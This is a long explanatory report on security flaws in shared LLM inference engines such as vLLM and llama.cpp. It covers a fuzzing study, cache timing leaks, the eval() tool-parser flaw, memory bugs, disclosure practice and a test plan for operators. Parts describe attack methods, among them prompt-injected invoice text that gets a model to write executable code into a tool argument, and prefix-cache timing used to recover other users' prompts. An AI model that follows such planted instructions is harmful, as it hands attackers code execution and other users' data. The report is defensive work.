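| Crash or freeze | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Sum | 8 | 5 | 13 | 10 |

The paper gives a total of 13 findings but doesn't account for two of them. The confirmed findings add up to 10, so the missing two are presumably among those the developers had not confirmed. Ten is the safer number to quote, although one of the corruption findings has since come into doubt.

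### Wrong answers, and a dispute about their cause

To test how corrupted state affects users, Zhao and colleagues gave school-level arithmetic problems to a larger model, Qwen3-8B. They ran each problem alone, alongside an ordinary request, and alongside a request that triggered the suspected cache bug, with ten trials of each. The answers were stable in the first two conditions, but some were wrong when the problem ran alongside the triggering request. The wrong answers were still fluent and usually well formatted.

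In one problem, a mother receives 24 baby outfits from a friend, twice as many at a party and 15 from her own mother. The model answered 87 every time when the problem ran alone, but 63 every time when it ran beside the triggering request, because it left out the first 24. In another problem, the model reached the correct answer, 20, but kept rechecking it until it ran out of space, and the grading program recorded the last number it found, 40. The researchers do not report what share of answers was spoiled overall.

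The attacker could not control what the wrong answers said. When the researchers replaced the text of the triggering request with two unrelated texts, each affected answer remained identical to the last bit. They conclude that the bug is neither prompt injection, in which one person's text changes the model's instructions, nor a direct leak of text. In July Brachfeld wrote that one user's private prompt had appeared in another's session, but these experiments don't show that. The claim may rest on a finding the researchers had not described in May.

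The bug behind this experiment, CVE-2026-7141, may not exist. Its GCVE (2026) record was tagged "disputed" as of its last update on 25 August. OSV's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026) quotes an unnamed third party who thinks ordinary batching explains the changed answers, because requests that arrive at different times form different batches and rounding differs between batches. A proposed patch also failed to fix the problem, which could mean the patch was poor or the diagnosis was wrong.

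The control runs, in which an ordinary neighbor changed nothing, and GRIEF's check for near-ties are evidence against the rounding explanation. But the ordinary neighbor may have given the batch a different shape than the triggering neighbor did. Rounding would depend on the batch's shape and not on the neighbor's text, so it could also explain why three different texts produced identical answers. In the published baby-outfit example, the two answers first differ where one has "times" and the other "multiplied by". Rounding could easily change which of these phrases the model picks, and an 8-billion-parameter model might then make the arithmetic error even without a bug.

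vLLM has a setting, VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1, that is meant to keep results the same however the engine groups requests. If the wrong answers persisted with it on, rounding could hardly be the cause. The paper reports no such run, so the question is open. For the firm, the difference matters less than it might seem, since either way somebody else's traffic turned a correct sum into a wrong one. If rounding is the cause, though, no data crossed between users, and updating vLLM won't make the effect go away.

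### One client that stalls everyone

The second experiment is less open to dispute because the effect is so large. Eight clients sent ordinary requests to a vLLM server, and the median wait for a first token was 12.1 milliseconds. In this initial period, 3,618 requests completed. Then another client began sending a valid but resource-intensive type of request, one at a time. Over the next 47 minutes, only 16 of the other clients' requests received a first token, with a median wait of 18.8 seconds. When the extra client stopped, the median returned to 12.2 milliseconds.

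Zhao and colleagues traced the server's activity and found that the GPU was sometimes idle while other users waited, so a queue behind the expensive request does not fully explain the delay. The expensive request created extra work for the engine core, the CPU program that decides what the GPU does next, and the operating system kept suspending that program. No request could advance while it was suspended. Fairer scheduling inside vLLM would not help much, because the scheduler is part of the suspended program.

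Common defenses could miss this attack. A limit on requests per minute does little against a client with only one request running. The server didn't crash or report errors, so a monitoring program that only checks whether it is up would have found nothing wrong. The GPU takes longer over each token on a larger model, so the extra processor work might matter less there, but the researchers didn't measure that.

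The third experiment tested SGLang with adapters. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that adjusts a model to one purpose, so that a legal department and a sales department can share a base model. GRIEF found a crash after about two minutes and fewer than 200 traces. The final trace had 53 events, and replaying it crashed a fresh server in about ten seconds. Every request in the trace was valid, but together they caused the scheduler's list of active adapters to differ from the set SGLang had loaded, and an internal check stopped the program.

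That check may have prevented something worse, such as answering one department with another's adapter, but it stopped the service for every department. The crash came some time after the requests that caused it, and the log showed successful answers in between, so an administrator would probably blame the wrong request. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-10300* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a crash in the same version and adapter code, so it is probably the same bug. Its severity score is only 3.7, and in July the project had still not accepted the proposed fix.

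These experiments used two small models, and the main tests ran on a single Nvidia H100, a data-center GPU. The firm has eight GPUs and presumably a much larger model, so the numbers won't carry over directly. The researchers argue that overload is an unlikely cause because they ran a small model on a fast GPU, which seems right for the crash and the stall. They did not test llama.cpp. A fuzzer also can't show that no further bugs exist, and eight hours is a short search.

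### When another user's data does come across

Two vulnerabilities from the summer of 2026 are closer to what people fear from a shared server. OSV's *CVE-2026-73558* (2026) describes an integer overflow in the GPU code of all vLLM versions before 0.27.0. vLLM multiplies a token's position in the batch by the amount of data per token to find where that token's data starts. If the product overflows, the GPU reads from the wrong place, which may hold data from another user's request in the same batch. Part or all of that user's result could then reach the wrong person.

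In this case, the failure was in the index arithmetic that keeps different users' requests separate within a batch. The entry's severity score is 5.3, partly because an attack is difficult. The firm can learn little about accidents from the score, and for a salary letter the harm is the same whether or not anyone intended it.

The other vulnerability, CVE-2026-53923, arises when vLLM runs a model from a GGUF file. Red Hat's *Bug 2491579 (CVE-2026-53923)* (2026) explains that vLLM set aside GPU memory for an unpacked array but filled only part of it because a size had been truncated. The rest kept its previous contents, possibly data from other users' requests. Versions from 0.5.5 until 0.23.1rc0 have the flaw. The firm can avoid it on any version by using GGUF files only on the laptops and safetensors files on the server.

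### Reading the cache with a stopwatch

Users can learn what others have sent even when the engine works as its developers intended. vLLM returns the first token sooner when it reuses cached blocks for a prompt that starts like an earlier one. A user can therefore send a guess and time the reply to find out whether someone else recently sent the same text. OSV's *CVE-2025-46570* (2025) lists this as a vulnerability in versions before 0.9.0.

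The advisory uses AUC to measure how well timing separates cached from uncached prompts. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen cached prompt looks faster than a randomly chosen uncached one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Kodem's copy of the advisory, *CVE-2025-46570*, gives an AUC of 0.571 for one matching token and says that an attacker can "reasonably distinguish" the two cases, which is generous for a figure so close to chance. The result for eight matching tokens is the worrying one, with an AUC of 0.99 in both Kodem's copy and OSV's *GHSA-4qjh-9fv9-r85r* (2025).

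vLLM reuses only complete blocks, normally of 16 tokens, so the test presumably used smaller ones. Larger blocks make guessing harder, because the attacker has to get all 16 tokens right before anything speeds up. That protects free text fairly well and standard letters badly. If the personnel department uses the same letter for every pay rise, a colleague may know all of it except the name and the amount. The attacker can't simply repeat a measurement to make it more certain, since the first attempt puts the guess itself into the cache.

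More patient attackers can extend a correct guess piece by piece. Promptfoo's *LLM Prefix Cache Reconstruction*, a database entry on research into this attack, lists personal data and secret instructions among the things attackers could recover. It lists vLLM, SGLang and commercial services that share cached text between customers as affected. CVE-2025-46570 nevertheless has a severity score of only 2.6. That is reasonable for a server with one user, but too low for one that the personnel and sales departments share.

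vLLM's remedy is a field called cache_salt, which a request can include. vLLM mixes this value into the label of the first cached block, so only requests with the same salt can share blocks. The field is optional. Kodem writes that upgrading to 0.9.0 removes the vulnerable code, but later versions still share blocks between users by default, so an operator who upgrades and changes nothing else keeps the leak. The operator can also switch prefix caching off altogether, at the price of computing every prompt from the beginning.

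For the firm, one salt per department is probably the best compromise. With the model dimensions used earlier, a standard instruction of 1,600 tokens takes up 400 MiB of cache, so ten departments with separate salts would need about 4 GB. If each of the 400 employees had a salt and all were active, the copies would need about 160 GB. vLLM would discard many of them and have to recompute them, which would slow down answers. Promptfoo describes a research defense, PrefixWall, that shares text at first and isolates what follows once several users have requested the same beginning. This would save memory, but vLLM already supports salts.

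The firm's chat program should set the salt, not the employee. The value should be long and random, because someone could guess a salt such as "personnel".

Salts don't help if the hash function is weak. vLLM finds cached blocks by a hash of their text, and OSV's *GHSA-rm76-4mrf-v9r8* (2025) describes versions that used Python's built-in hash function. An attacker could construct a prompt with the same hash as another, and vLLM would then answer from the wrong cached results. The firm should therefore choose a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 in vLLM's prefix-caching settings.

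### A test plan for the firm

vLLM 0.27.0 includes the available fixes for the vulnerabilities above, although stopping the cache leak also requires salts. Checking the version number won't reveal whether the firm's own settings work or whether other faults remain. To test for these, the administrator can take two of the eight GPUs out of service for a night and run a separate server on them with the same model, version and settings, but no real prompts.

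1. Switch off what nobody uses. For this firm that means video input and prompt embeddings. The administrator then sends one harmless request of each kind and confirms that the server refuses it. This would have closed the way to both memory-safety bugs in this section that came from clients' data, even before the fixes existed.

2. Provoke errors. The test program sends damaged images and incomplete requests to every address the server offers, including those that stream their replies, and searches the responses for memory addresses, file paths and user names. Testing only the main address would have missed the leaks that remained after vLLM's first repair.

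3. Plant code words. Twenty invented users each get a random word that appears in all their prompts, and their requests overlap, with some cancelled halfway. The program searches every answer for the other nineteen words. Afterwards, the cache memory in use should fall back to its starting level.

4. Compare answers. A hundred questions with known answers run alone and then under load, with randomness off. If the batch-invariant setting works with the firm's model, differences deserve investigation. Without it, the administrator can use GRIEF's rule and ignore near-ties. Numerical comparison can also become a routine check after each update.

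5. Play the greedy neighbor. One client sends the most expensive requests that the settings allow, one at a time, while others send normal ones. If the others' median wait more than doubles, the administrator lowers the limits on what a single request may ask for, and repeats the test. In daily use, a small test request every minute can raise an alarm when the first token is late.

6. Time the cache. One test account sends a long text, and an account in another department sends the same text. Over some fifty different texts, the second account should wait as long as it does for texts that nobody has sent before. Two accounts in the same department should show a clear difference, otherwise the test isn't sensitive enough.

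Even if a test finds no leaked code words, leaks could still be frequent in real use. If no word turns up in N independent requests, the true leak rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence, so a night of 30,000 requests would rule out rates above 1 in 10,000 at that confidence level. If the 400 employees each send 20 requests per day, or 8,000 in total, a rate just under that limit would still mean a leak on most days. The formula also assumes that test traffic resembles real traffic, but these faults tend to depend on particular timings, which the test may not reproduce.

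Running GRIEF itself on a second night would search more of those timings. Zhao and colleagues have released the framework online without the traces that trigger particular bugs, and they advise people to use it only on systems they own or have permission to test. GRIEF needs someone who can set it up and judge its findings, and a firm of 400 may not have such a person.

If one user's code word appears in another's answer, the administrator should stop letting departments share a server until the cause is known. The test program should save the time and content of every request from the start, because vLLM's developers may not be able to reproduce the fault from the failing request alone.

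## Judging how changes are reviewed and flaws are handled

If the firm's tests turn up one user's code word in another user's answer, the administrator has to send the saved requests to somebody. What happens next depends on how the project works, and neither vLLM nor llama.cpp owes its users a repair. An operator can still find out roughly what to expect, because both projects publish their rules and do most of their work in public. Five questions cover most of it:

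1. Who may merge a change, which means adding it to the official code?
2. How many other people have to approve it first?
3. Which automated checks can stop it?
4. Who receives reports of vulnerabilities, and what do they accept as one?
5. How soon do fixes come, and do they repair the whole fault?

### One approval at vLLM

vLLM's *Committers* page lists 61 active committers, the people who can merge changes. Under vLLM's *Governance Process*, a proposed change, or pull request, needs approval from at least one committer. If the files it touches have designated owners, the owners should do the review. Five lead maintainers may merge trivial changes and urgent fixes directly.

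The project's servers also test each change automatically, and a failed test normally blocks the merge. Lead maintainers can override the block if the failure is unrelated to the change. A project that supports this much hardware probably needs such a rule, since tests can also fail because a test machine is broken. But it lets a few busy people decide which failures matter, and they may want the change merged that day.

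Merge rights are hard to get. An existing committer has to nominate the candidate, the other committers discuss and vote, and a two-week feedback period follows. Past committers had typically contributed 30 or more substantial changes and reviewed about ten by other people. An attacker would need months of useful work to get that far, but they may not need merge rights, since persuading one committer that a harmful change is safe could be enough.

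Honest mistakes are a more common problem, and a single reviewer catches only the kinds of mistake they look for. Most of vLLM's committers specialize in areas such as GPU code, scheduling or a particular brand of hardware. The page lists four owners for the code that parses tool calls and one for security. The project's stated design values are performance, ease of use, wide coverage of models and hardware, production readiness, and extensibility. Security isn't among them, so a reviewer who follows them has no particular prompt to ask what an attacker could do with a change.

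The approver may also work for the same company as the author. Contributors to vLLM often work closely together within organizations, according to its governance page, which doesn't require an approval from outside, so two colleagues with the same deadline can get a change into the engine. Committer status belongs to the person, so committers keep their merge rights when they change jobs.

### From a prompt to Python's eval()

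CVE-2025-9141, the flaw in which vLLM ran part of a model's output as code, got through this process in the summer of 2025.

In a tool call, an invoice amount arrives as the text "1250", and the parser has to convert it to a number. The parser converts each parameter according to the type given in the client's description of the tool. When vLLM's parser for the Qwen3-Coder models didn't recognize a type, it passed the value to eval(), a Python function that runs a string as Python code. eval() turns "[3, 5]" into a list of two numbers, which is presumably what the parser's author intended, but if the string calls an operating-system function, eval() runs that call too.

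An attacker therefore only had to get the model to write the code as a tool argument (OSV, *PYSEC-2026-2014*, 2026). This isn't difficult for a client who writes both the prompt and the tool description. Wiz's *CVE-2025-9141* describes an attack in which the client defines a tool with an unfamiliar parameter type and asks the model to fill in a Python expression. The flaw, which has a severity score of 8.8, affected only servers whose operators had turned on automatic tool calls and selected this parser.

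In *CVE-2025-9141*, Red Hat rates the flaw one step below critical because the attacker needs valid login credentials. That assumption is weak for a model that reads other people's documents. A supplier has no API key, but the text of its invoice reaches the model when someone in accounts uploads it. If the ledger tool had a parameter of an unrecognized type, an instruction printed on the invoice might have been enough to exploit the flaw. However, the firm's vision model would probably have used a different parser.

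According to Wiz, vLLM's developers merged the parser in July 2025, and version 0.10.0 was the first affected release. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141 vllm* (2025), an entry in the company's bug tracker, dates from 19 August and has a deadline of 20 August. On that day the developers disclosed the flaw and released version 0.10.1.1, which removed the call to eval(). The dangerous line was in the code for less than two months. These entries don't give the date of the original report, so we can't tell from them how quickly the developers reacted.

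This flaw was easy to find. Python has a safer function, `literal_eval`, which accepts numbers and lists but refuses function calls. Common code checkers can warn about every use of `eval()`, and if such a warning blocks merging, someone has to look at the line and justify it. An operator can do a rough version of this check by searching an engine's source code for `eval(`, `exec(` and `pickle.load`. Some of the hits will be harmless, but any that handle text from a client or a model are worth asking the developers about.

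### Reports and severity levels at vLLM

vLLM has had a vulnerability management team since December 2024, when Simon Mo, one of the project's leaders, approved the proposal by russellb (2024), in *Create a vulnerability management team*. Researchers report flaws privately through GitHub. As vLLM's *Vulnerability Management* page describes it, the team assesses each report, works out a fix with the maintainers, writes an advisory and publishes it together with a release. The release notes are supposed to refer to the advisory.

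The page names four people to contact in urgent cases. The committers page lists one of them, Russell Bryant, who proposed the team, as a former committer who is no longer active. The governance page also names a project lead who appears on the committers page as a former committer. Out-of-date lists matter little as long as reports go through GitHub, but an operator shouldn't assume that four people are working on security.

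vLLM's security policy sorts flaws into four levels. The last column of the table sets flaws from the earlier sections beside them, placed by score alone. The developers also consider defaults and typical uses, so they may have rated some of these differently.

| Level | Usual CVSS score | Examples or description in the policy | A flaw with such a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 9.0 or more | Remote code execution without any account | The video and image chain, CVE-2026-22778 (9.8) |
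| High | 7.0 to 8.9 | Remote code execution in limited settings | eval() in the tool parser, CVE-2025-9141 (8.8) |
| Moderate | 4.0 to 6.9 | Denial of service, with no data breach | The overflow that mixes results within a batch, CVE-2026-73558 (5.3) |
| Low | Below 4.0 | Side-channel attacks, hash collisions | Timing the cache, CVE-2025-46570 (2.6) |

These levels suit an operator who mainly fears a takeover of the machine, but they work less well for a server shared by several departments, because the flaws in the two lower rows can let one user affect another. The batch overflow is rated moderate, although the policy reserves that level for flaws without a data breach. The firm should keep its own list of flaws that can cross between users and treat them as urgent whatever their level.

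A flaw's severity level also affects how much outsiders can learn before a fix is ready. The developers reportedly prepare fixes for critical and high-severity flaws in a private copy of the code, and fixes for moderate and low-severity ones in public pull requests. Public pull requests save work and let more people check the fix, but attackers can read them too. Red Hat (2026) recorded a case in May in which an exploit for a denial-of-service flaw in vLLM 0.19.0 was public while the fix was still waiting to be accepted.

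For some flaws rated above low severity, the developers warn selected organizations by private email, typically a few days before the release. *Security pre-notification policy for vLLM project* (Sidhpurwala, 2025) announced this arrangement on 20 August 2025, the day the eval() flaw became public. At first only distributors of open-source operating systems could join. The policy text on GitHub also admits organizations that use vLLM if they have a substantial deployment, an established security team with compliance measures, or a record of contributing. The team decides case by case. A firm with one server would have trouble qualifying, and it would gain little from a few days' warning about a fix it can't install yet.

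Red Hat's tracker entry of 19 August, which describes the eval() flaw only as a "critical issue in vllm", looks like the result of advance warning. Red Hat probably didn't need an email to learn of the flaw, because at least two of the team's four contacts seem to have worked there at the time. Sidhpurwala wrote his announcement from a Red Hat address and copied in Bryant at another. One of vLLM's five lead maintainers also has "redhat" in his account name.

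This is mostly good for other users of vLLM. Red Hat sells products built on the engine, so it has a commercial reason to pay people to handle reports, and paid staff can keep working when volunteers would run out of time. The risk is that much of the work depends on one company's priorities. Knowing about a flaw early also doesn't guarantee early fixes for Red Hat's customers, since months passed between the video flaw and the company's advisories.

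vLLM's developers have been less successful at making repairs complete. They needed three fixes to close the known ways around trust_remote_code, and the flaw in prompt embeddings also came back. In January 2026, GitLab's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026) described the first fix for that flaw as insufficient, because it had only turned the feature off by default and left the cause in place. OSV, by contrast, credits the same fix with turning PyTorch's position check back on. Whichever account is right, someone who had enabled the feature and trusted the first advisory could still have had a server that clients could crash, and the fault with two simultaneous loads came on top of that.

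### What llama.cpp accepts as a vulnerability

llama.cpp divides its developers into three groups. llama.cpp's *CONTRIBUTING.md*, in a version from September 2025, describes contributors without special rights, collaborators who look after parts of the code, and maintainers who merge changes once the owners of the affected code have approved them. A maintainer is supposed to understand a change before merging it, but maintainers also rely on the code owners' judgement for the decision. The quality of a review therefore depends mostly on whoever owns the file.

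Important changes to llama.cpp can be merged with little review, as a change to its security rules shows. On 11 January 2026, pull request 18752 narrowed the project's definition of a vulnerability. Its author asked two people to review it, one of them Georgi Gerganov, the project's founder. The other reviewer approved and merged it, and the record shows no approval from Gerganov. The document determines which flaws the project treats as security problems, so this level of review may be too light, even if it would be adequate for other text documents.

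llama.cpp's policy after the change covers the core library, the ggml code underneath it, the Python tools for GGUF files, and llama-server. For the server it excludes the web interface, experimental features, and features that the developers don't recommend for untrusted environments, in addition to denial of service. People who find flaws in bundled third-party code should report them to the projects that wrote it. A report must include a working demonstration, and the maintainers may close one that doesn't.

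The policy also tells operators not to use llama-server or the RPC backend, which spreads a model's work over several machines, on an untrusted network. Nothing covered by the policy's advice on secure use counts as a vulnerability. Read strictly, this could exclude a memory-safety bug that an outsider exploits over the internet, even though the policy lists the server's code as in scope. An operator who exposes llama-server has to assume that the maintainers may not take responsibility for security problems that result.

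Because the maintainers are volunteers, they ask for at least 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it. They want reports kept private so that attackers have less chance to use a flaw before it is patched. The narrower definition also fits their limited time. In the same document, they ask other collaborators to help review private reports, which suggests they receive more than they can handle.

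Their rules on AI have become stricter too. An earlier version of llama.cpp's *SECURITY.md* let researchers use AI to find flaws and write reports if they disclosed how they had used it and checked the report thoroughly by hand. The later policy allows AI only as an assistant and rejects reports that AI has written by itself. The policy doesn't give a reason, but other projects' experience suggests one. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026), a message to the public mailing list oss-security, describes a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from researchers who use language models to look for flaws. A false report takes its sender almost no effort, while a volunteer may spend an evening disproving it. The demand for a working demonstration moves some of that work back to the sender.

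A real flaw may go unfixed because the report broke a rule. An administrator who finds a flaw in llama.cpp with an AI tool should first check whether the policy covers the affected feature, then reproduce the flaw with a script and write the report personally.

The two projects also treat AI-written code differently. vLLM accepts it if a person has reviewed every changed line, run the relevant tests and disclosed the use of AI. llama.cpp's *AGENTS.md* instructs AI agents to tell their users that the project doesn't accept AI-generated pull requests. Such a rule is hard to enforce, because a careful person can submit generated code without saying so, but it gives maintainers grounds to close a doubtful pull request quickly.

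Even flaws within the policy's scope can become public before there is a fix. In January 2026, Debian (2026) passed on a warning about CVE-2026-21869, a flaw in llama-server. According to the warning, no fix existed at the time. Clients can set n_discard, the number of old tokens to drop when a conversation no longer fits into the model's memory. The server didn't check that this number was positive, so a negative number made it calculate a reversed range and write outside its memory. This could crash the server or possibly let an attacker run code.

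Flaws in llama.cpp's RPC server have been handled with mixed results. Two were published a day apart in August. According to Intruder's *CVE-2026-78147* (2026), GitHub automatically closed the report of the first because nobody had responded to it for some time. The fix for the second was waiting for acceptance, according to Intruder's *CVE-2026-78148* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, reported that the developers released a fix for CVE-2026-137567 on 24 November, two days before the security company VulnCheck disclosed the flaw. This flaw was far more serious than the August ones, with a severity score of 9.8, and ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) lists builds from b11450 until b12658 as affected. The maintainers therefore repair code that they advise people not to expose, at least when the flaw is serious enough.

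### Cyera's dispute with llama.cpp

The most serious complaint about how llama.cpp handles reports comes from Cyera researchers Tokarev and Itach. In August 2026 they published ten CVEs in llama.cpp, five of which were still unfixed in build b9445 when they checked it on 1 June.

Their timeline begins on 13 July 2025 with a report of an overflow in llama_batch_init, which allocates memory for a batch of tokens. The project closed the report without a fix on 5 January 2026, after 176 days, nearly twice the time the maintainers ask for. Meanwhile, the researchers had asked MITRE, which runs the CVE system, for CVE numbers and had received none after months of follow-up. VulnCheck, which can also issue them, reserved the ten in May.

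The two highest-rated flaws concern an option of llama-server named --sleep-idle-seconds. It makes the server remove the model from memory after a period without requests, and load it again when the next request arrives. Tokarev and Itach found that a request could arrive at exactly the wrong moment:

1. A request comes in. The part of the server that handles it checks that the model is loaded and begins to read a long message.
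2. The main part of the server has not yet seen this request as work. It decides that the server is idle and releases the model's memory.
3. The attacker sends further messages of about 17,800 bytes. The released block was 17,816 bytes long, so the system may reuse it for one of these.
4. The first request now looks up the model's vocabulary at the old address and finds the attacker's bytes there.

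Programmers call this a use-after-free. In the researchers' tests on Linux, the attacker's data ended up in the right place about once in 100 attempts, and the server then read from an address the researchers had chosen. They did not go on to run code, which would also require getting around address randomization and building a convincing fake vocabulary.

The official record, VulnCheck's *llama.cpp b7492–b9060 Use-After-Free RCE via llama-server* (2026), describes a flaw that lets attackers without an account execute arbitrary code, and rates it 9.2 on the newest CVSS scale and 8.1 on the previous one. Such an attack may well be possible, but the researchers had not demonstrated it. It would also be slow. If the server goes to sleep after ten idle minutes, 100 attempts would take at least 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours, and some failed attempts would crash the server.

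Most installations can avoid the problem. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43631* states that servers without the sleep option are unaffected, and recommends switching the option off. At the hypothetical firm, this takes the administrator a few minutes per laptop, or no time if nobody runs llama-server.

The version range in the record, b7492 to b9060, can mislead because b9060 was just the latest build when the researchers requested the CVE. They found the flaw still present in b9445, which a scanner would report as safe if it treated b9060 as the last affected build. Debian's *CVE-2026-43631* lists the status of its newer package as "undetermined", meaning Debian hasn't established whether the flaw remains. When a flaw has no confirmed fix, an operator should look for the change that repaired the code rather than rely on a version number outside the listed range.

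Cyera has an interest in these findings because it sells a data security platform. Its companion article for business readers, *Local AI Security Fragility*, warns financial firms, defense contractors and healthcare providers about the engine. The interest is somewhat indirect, since Cyera notes in its article on Bleeding Llama that its platform doesn't yet cover Ollama. Readers can check the technical part without trusting the company, because the researchers name the functions involved and published patches for the five open flaws. But an operator who installs those patches depends on Cyera to keep them working with later builds.

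The account of how the maintainers behaved is harder to check because it comes from one side. Neither Cyera's articles nor the trade-press summary by Underhill (2026), in *DEF CON 34*, quotes a reply from the maintainers. Some of the closures may have been reasonable. The researchers reported flaws in a sample Android program on 7 January 2026, three weeks after the developers had replaced the program's code, and the maintainers closed the reports the same day. (Tokarev and Itach consider the replacement only a partial fix.) For llama_batch_init, the maintainers might have argued that programs calling the function should check the numbers they pass to it. The sleep flaw is different. A server should be able to use an option it advertises without reading memory it has released, and the maintainers' policy covers memory-safety bugs like this one in the server's own code.

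Other researchers set their own deadlines. vuln.today's *ZDI-CAN-30902* (2026) lists a llama.cpp flaw with a score of 8.1 that Nicholas Zubrisky of TrendAI Research reported on 22 May 2026. The deadline of 19 September allows 120 days, a month more than the maintainers request.

### Six findings without numbers

Some reports bypass the projects' disclosure process. On 15 May 2026, someone who gave only a numerical email address posted six flaws in llama.cpp's GGUF parsers to oss-security. The message, 135266653 (2026), in *Security Advisory*, lists the same date for discovery and publication, so the maintainers had no time to respond. It contains no CVE numbers, although the poster considers one finding a candidate for a CVE.

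That finding, rated critical, concerns the alignment value, which sets the spacing of the arrays in a file. The parser accepts very large values, which can overflow on a 32-bit system and send the program to the wrong place in the file. The firm's laptops almost certainly have 64-bit systems, so this overflow would not affect them. Another finding is that the parser accepts text entries of up to 1 GB and lists of about a billion entries. In theory a file could require an exabyte of memory, but the likely result is a crash.

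The third is more relevant to the firm because it concerns the Python reader, which the administrator might use to inspect downloaded files before anyone opens them. A GGUF array can have at most four dimensions, and the C++ parser rejects files that declare more. The Python reader apparently doesn't, so a file with a false number could make it try to read about 32 GB, which could disable it. This is another reason to inspect files in a sandbox with a memory limit, and to check the number of dimensions first.

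The severity ratings are the author's own and probably too high, but a tool that searches only for CVE numbers would have missed all six findings. An administrator who relies on llama.cpp should therefore also follow its GitHub issues and the oss-security mailing list. This takes more time than reading CVE alerts, and much of what they find there will be wrong or irrelevant.

### Checking the rules against the record

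A project's written rules describe what it intends, so the administrator should also check what its developers have recently done. For vLLM, a useful sample that takes an afternoon to review would be the last 30 merged changes to the code that handles images, tool calls and model loading, because earlier flaws were in those parts. For each change, the administrator notes who approved it, whether that person works for the author's employer, how long the review took, and whether anyone merged it despite a failed test. Some employer entries will stay blank because account names don't always reveal where someone works.

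If all 30 changes had an independent approval, the true share of changes without one is probably below 10%, by the same 3/N rule as for the code words. A few unapproved changes needn't be alarming, particularly if they are small corrections. A large parser change approved within minutes is more worrying than an unapproved spelling fix.

For each of the project's last ten advisories, the administrator can then record when the flaw was reported, when a release fixed it, and whether it came up again in a later advisory. The sample should also include reports that the maintainers rejected, where these are public. The number of advisories is a poor measure of quality, because a project with many may just have more people looking for flaws. Repeated fixes to the same function are more informative, because they show where the next flaw is likely to be and which features the firm should switch off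 first.

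## Comparing inference engines with older infrastructure

An administrator who has gone through vLLM's advisories may know how often its developers repair the same function twice, but not whether that is unusual. Four older programs that also handle input from strangers offer a comparison, and the firm in the example presumably relies on most of them already:

- nginx is a web server. It takes requests from the internet and often stands in front of other servers.
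- OpenSSL is a cryptographic library. It sets up encrypted connections, so it has to parse messages from people it hasn't identified yet.
- KVM is the part of the Linux kernel that lets one computer run several virtual machines. It has to keep a hostile virtual machine away from the others.
- Firecracker is a program from Amazon that starts small virtual machines on top of KVM. It gives each one a few simulated devices, such as a disk and a network card.

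The Linux distribution Debian counts 353,828 lines of C++ and 51,268 of C in its early-2026 package of llama.cpp (build 8064). The nearest equivalent for vLLM is a count of 785,645 lines of Python as of 30 April 2026, from Codeego's *Economical and Technical Assessment* (2026), which was written for venture-capital investors.

Codeego is a weaker source than Debian. Its table omits CUDA, the language of Nvidia's GPU code, although the language breakdown on a GitHub copy of vLLM lists CUDA at 6.3%. Codeego also reports that tests cover about 75% of the code and that an outside service tracks this coverage. But Luu (2026), in *Keeping vLLM Production Quality*, an insider's account of the project's testing, lists coverage reporting as still to be built.

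The table's entries for the older programs are approximate and describe the projects as of about 2025, unless a cell gives another date. Anyone basing a decision on an entry should check it against the project's current documents. A dash marks an open question, not a "no".

| | vLLM | llama.cpp | nginx | OpenSSL | KVM | Firecracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 785,645 of Python (Codeego, April 2026) | 405,096 of C and C++ (Debian, early 2026) | 100,000 to 250,000 | More than 500,000 | Tens of thousands per processor family | About 50,000 (Amazon's engineers, 2020) |
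| Main languages | Python, CUDA, C++ | C++, C | C | C | C | Rust |
| Releases | Every two weeks since November 2025 (Luu) | Often several builds a day | Every month or two | Every six months | Every nine or ten weeks, with Linux | Every few months |
| Long-term support | None known | None known | Stable branch, about a year | Five years for selected versions | Two years or more for selected kernels | About six months per version |
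| Required reviewers | One committer | Owners of the affected code, then a maintainer | – | Two committers | No fixed number, review by mailing list | Two maintainers |
| Continuous fuzzing | None in Luu's account (July 2026) | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Outside audits | – | – | – | Yes, since Heartbleed | – | – |
| Paid security staff | Some, through companies such as Red Hat | Volunteers, by its own policy | Yes, at its owner F5 | Yes | Yes, at Red Hat, Google and others | Yes, at Amazon |

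### What the line counts leave out

Line counts give a rough idea of how much a reviewer would have to read, and llama.cpp's is growing quickly. Debian counted about 305,000 lines of C and C++ in build 5882 and about 439,000 in build 8611, an increase of 44%. Between builds 8064 and 8611, the code grew by 34,402 lines. One person reading 200 lines an hour would need 172 hours to read that many, not counting changes to existing lines.

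These line counts are imperfect. Debian lists 11,788 lines of Lisp in build 8064 of llama.cpp, which almost certainly contains none. The counting tool probably mistook GPU code written in OpenCL for Lisp, because OpenCL files usually end in .cl, an ending that Lisp programmers also use. Codeego's figure for vLLM probably includes the 256,108 lines of tests that Codeego mentions elsewhere. Excluding them would leave about 530,000 lines that could run on the firm's server.

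Most of vLLM's code will never run at a firm that uses only one model architecture. According to Luu, vLLM supports more than 1,000. An employee who sends requests to the server can reach the code for the firm's architecture and the code that all models share. A hostile model publisher can reach more by naming another architecture in the model's configuration file. The amount of reachable code therefore depends on the attacker, and a line count doesn't measure it.

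Codeego's count also leaves out code that vLLM borrows, such as the faulty video decoder from FFmpeg. Firecracker's count has the same problem to a lesser degree. Its 50,000 lines compare well with the other entries, but Firecracker protects nothing unless KVM and the rest of the host's kernel also work, and Linux as a whole has tens of millions of lines.

The risk also depends on the language. Memory-safety bugs are possible in all 405,000 lines of llama.cpp's C and C++. Codeego counts only about 32,000 lines of C++ and header files in vLLM, though this omits the CUDA code. On this measure, vLLM looks considerably better than its total size suggests. Memory-safe languages still allow other kinds of flaws, however. The eval() flaw was in Python code, and Firecracker could grant access to the wrong file even though it is written in Rust.

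In the post *Mini-SGLang* (LMSYS, 2025), SGLang's developers write that SGLang has nearly 300,000 lines of Python, a size they already consider a barrier for people who want to understand the code.

### Speed, reviews and tests

vLLM's developers merged 1,918 changes in June 2026, or 64 a day, which Luu compares with other large projects such as PyTorch and Kubernetes. If the project's 61 active committers shared the approvals equally, each would have had about 31 that month. That seems manageable, but the work surely isn't spread equally, and a change to a GPU routine can take far longer to check than a corrected error message.

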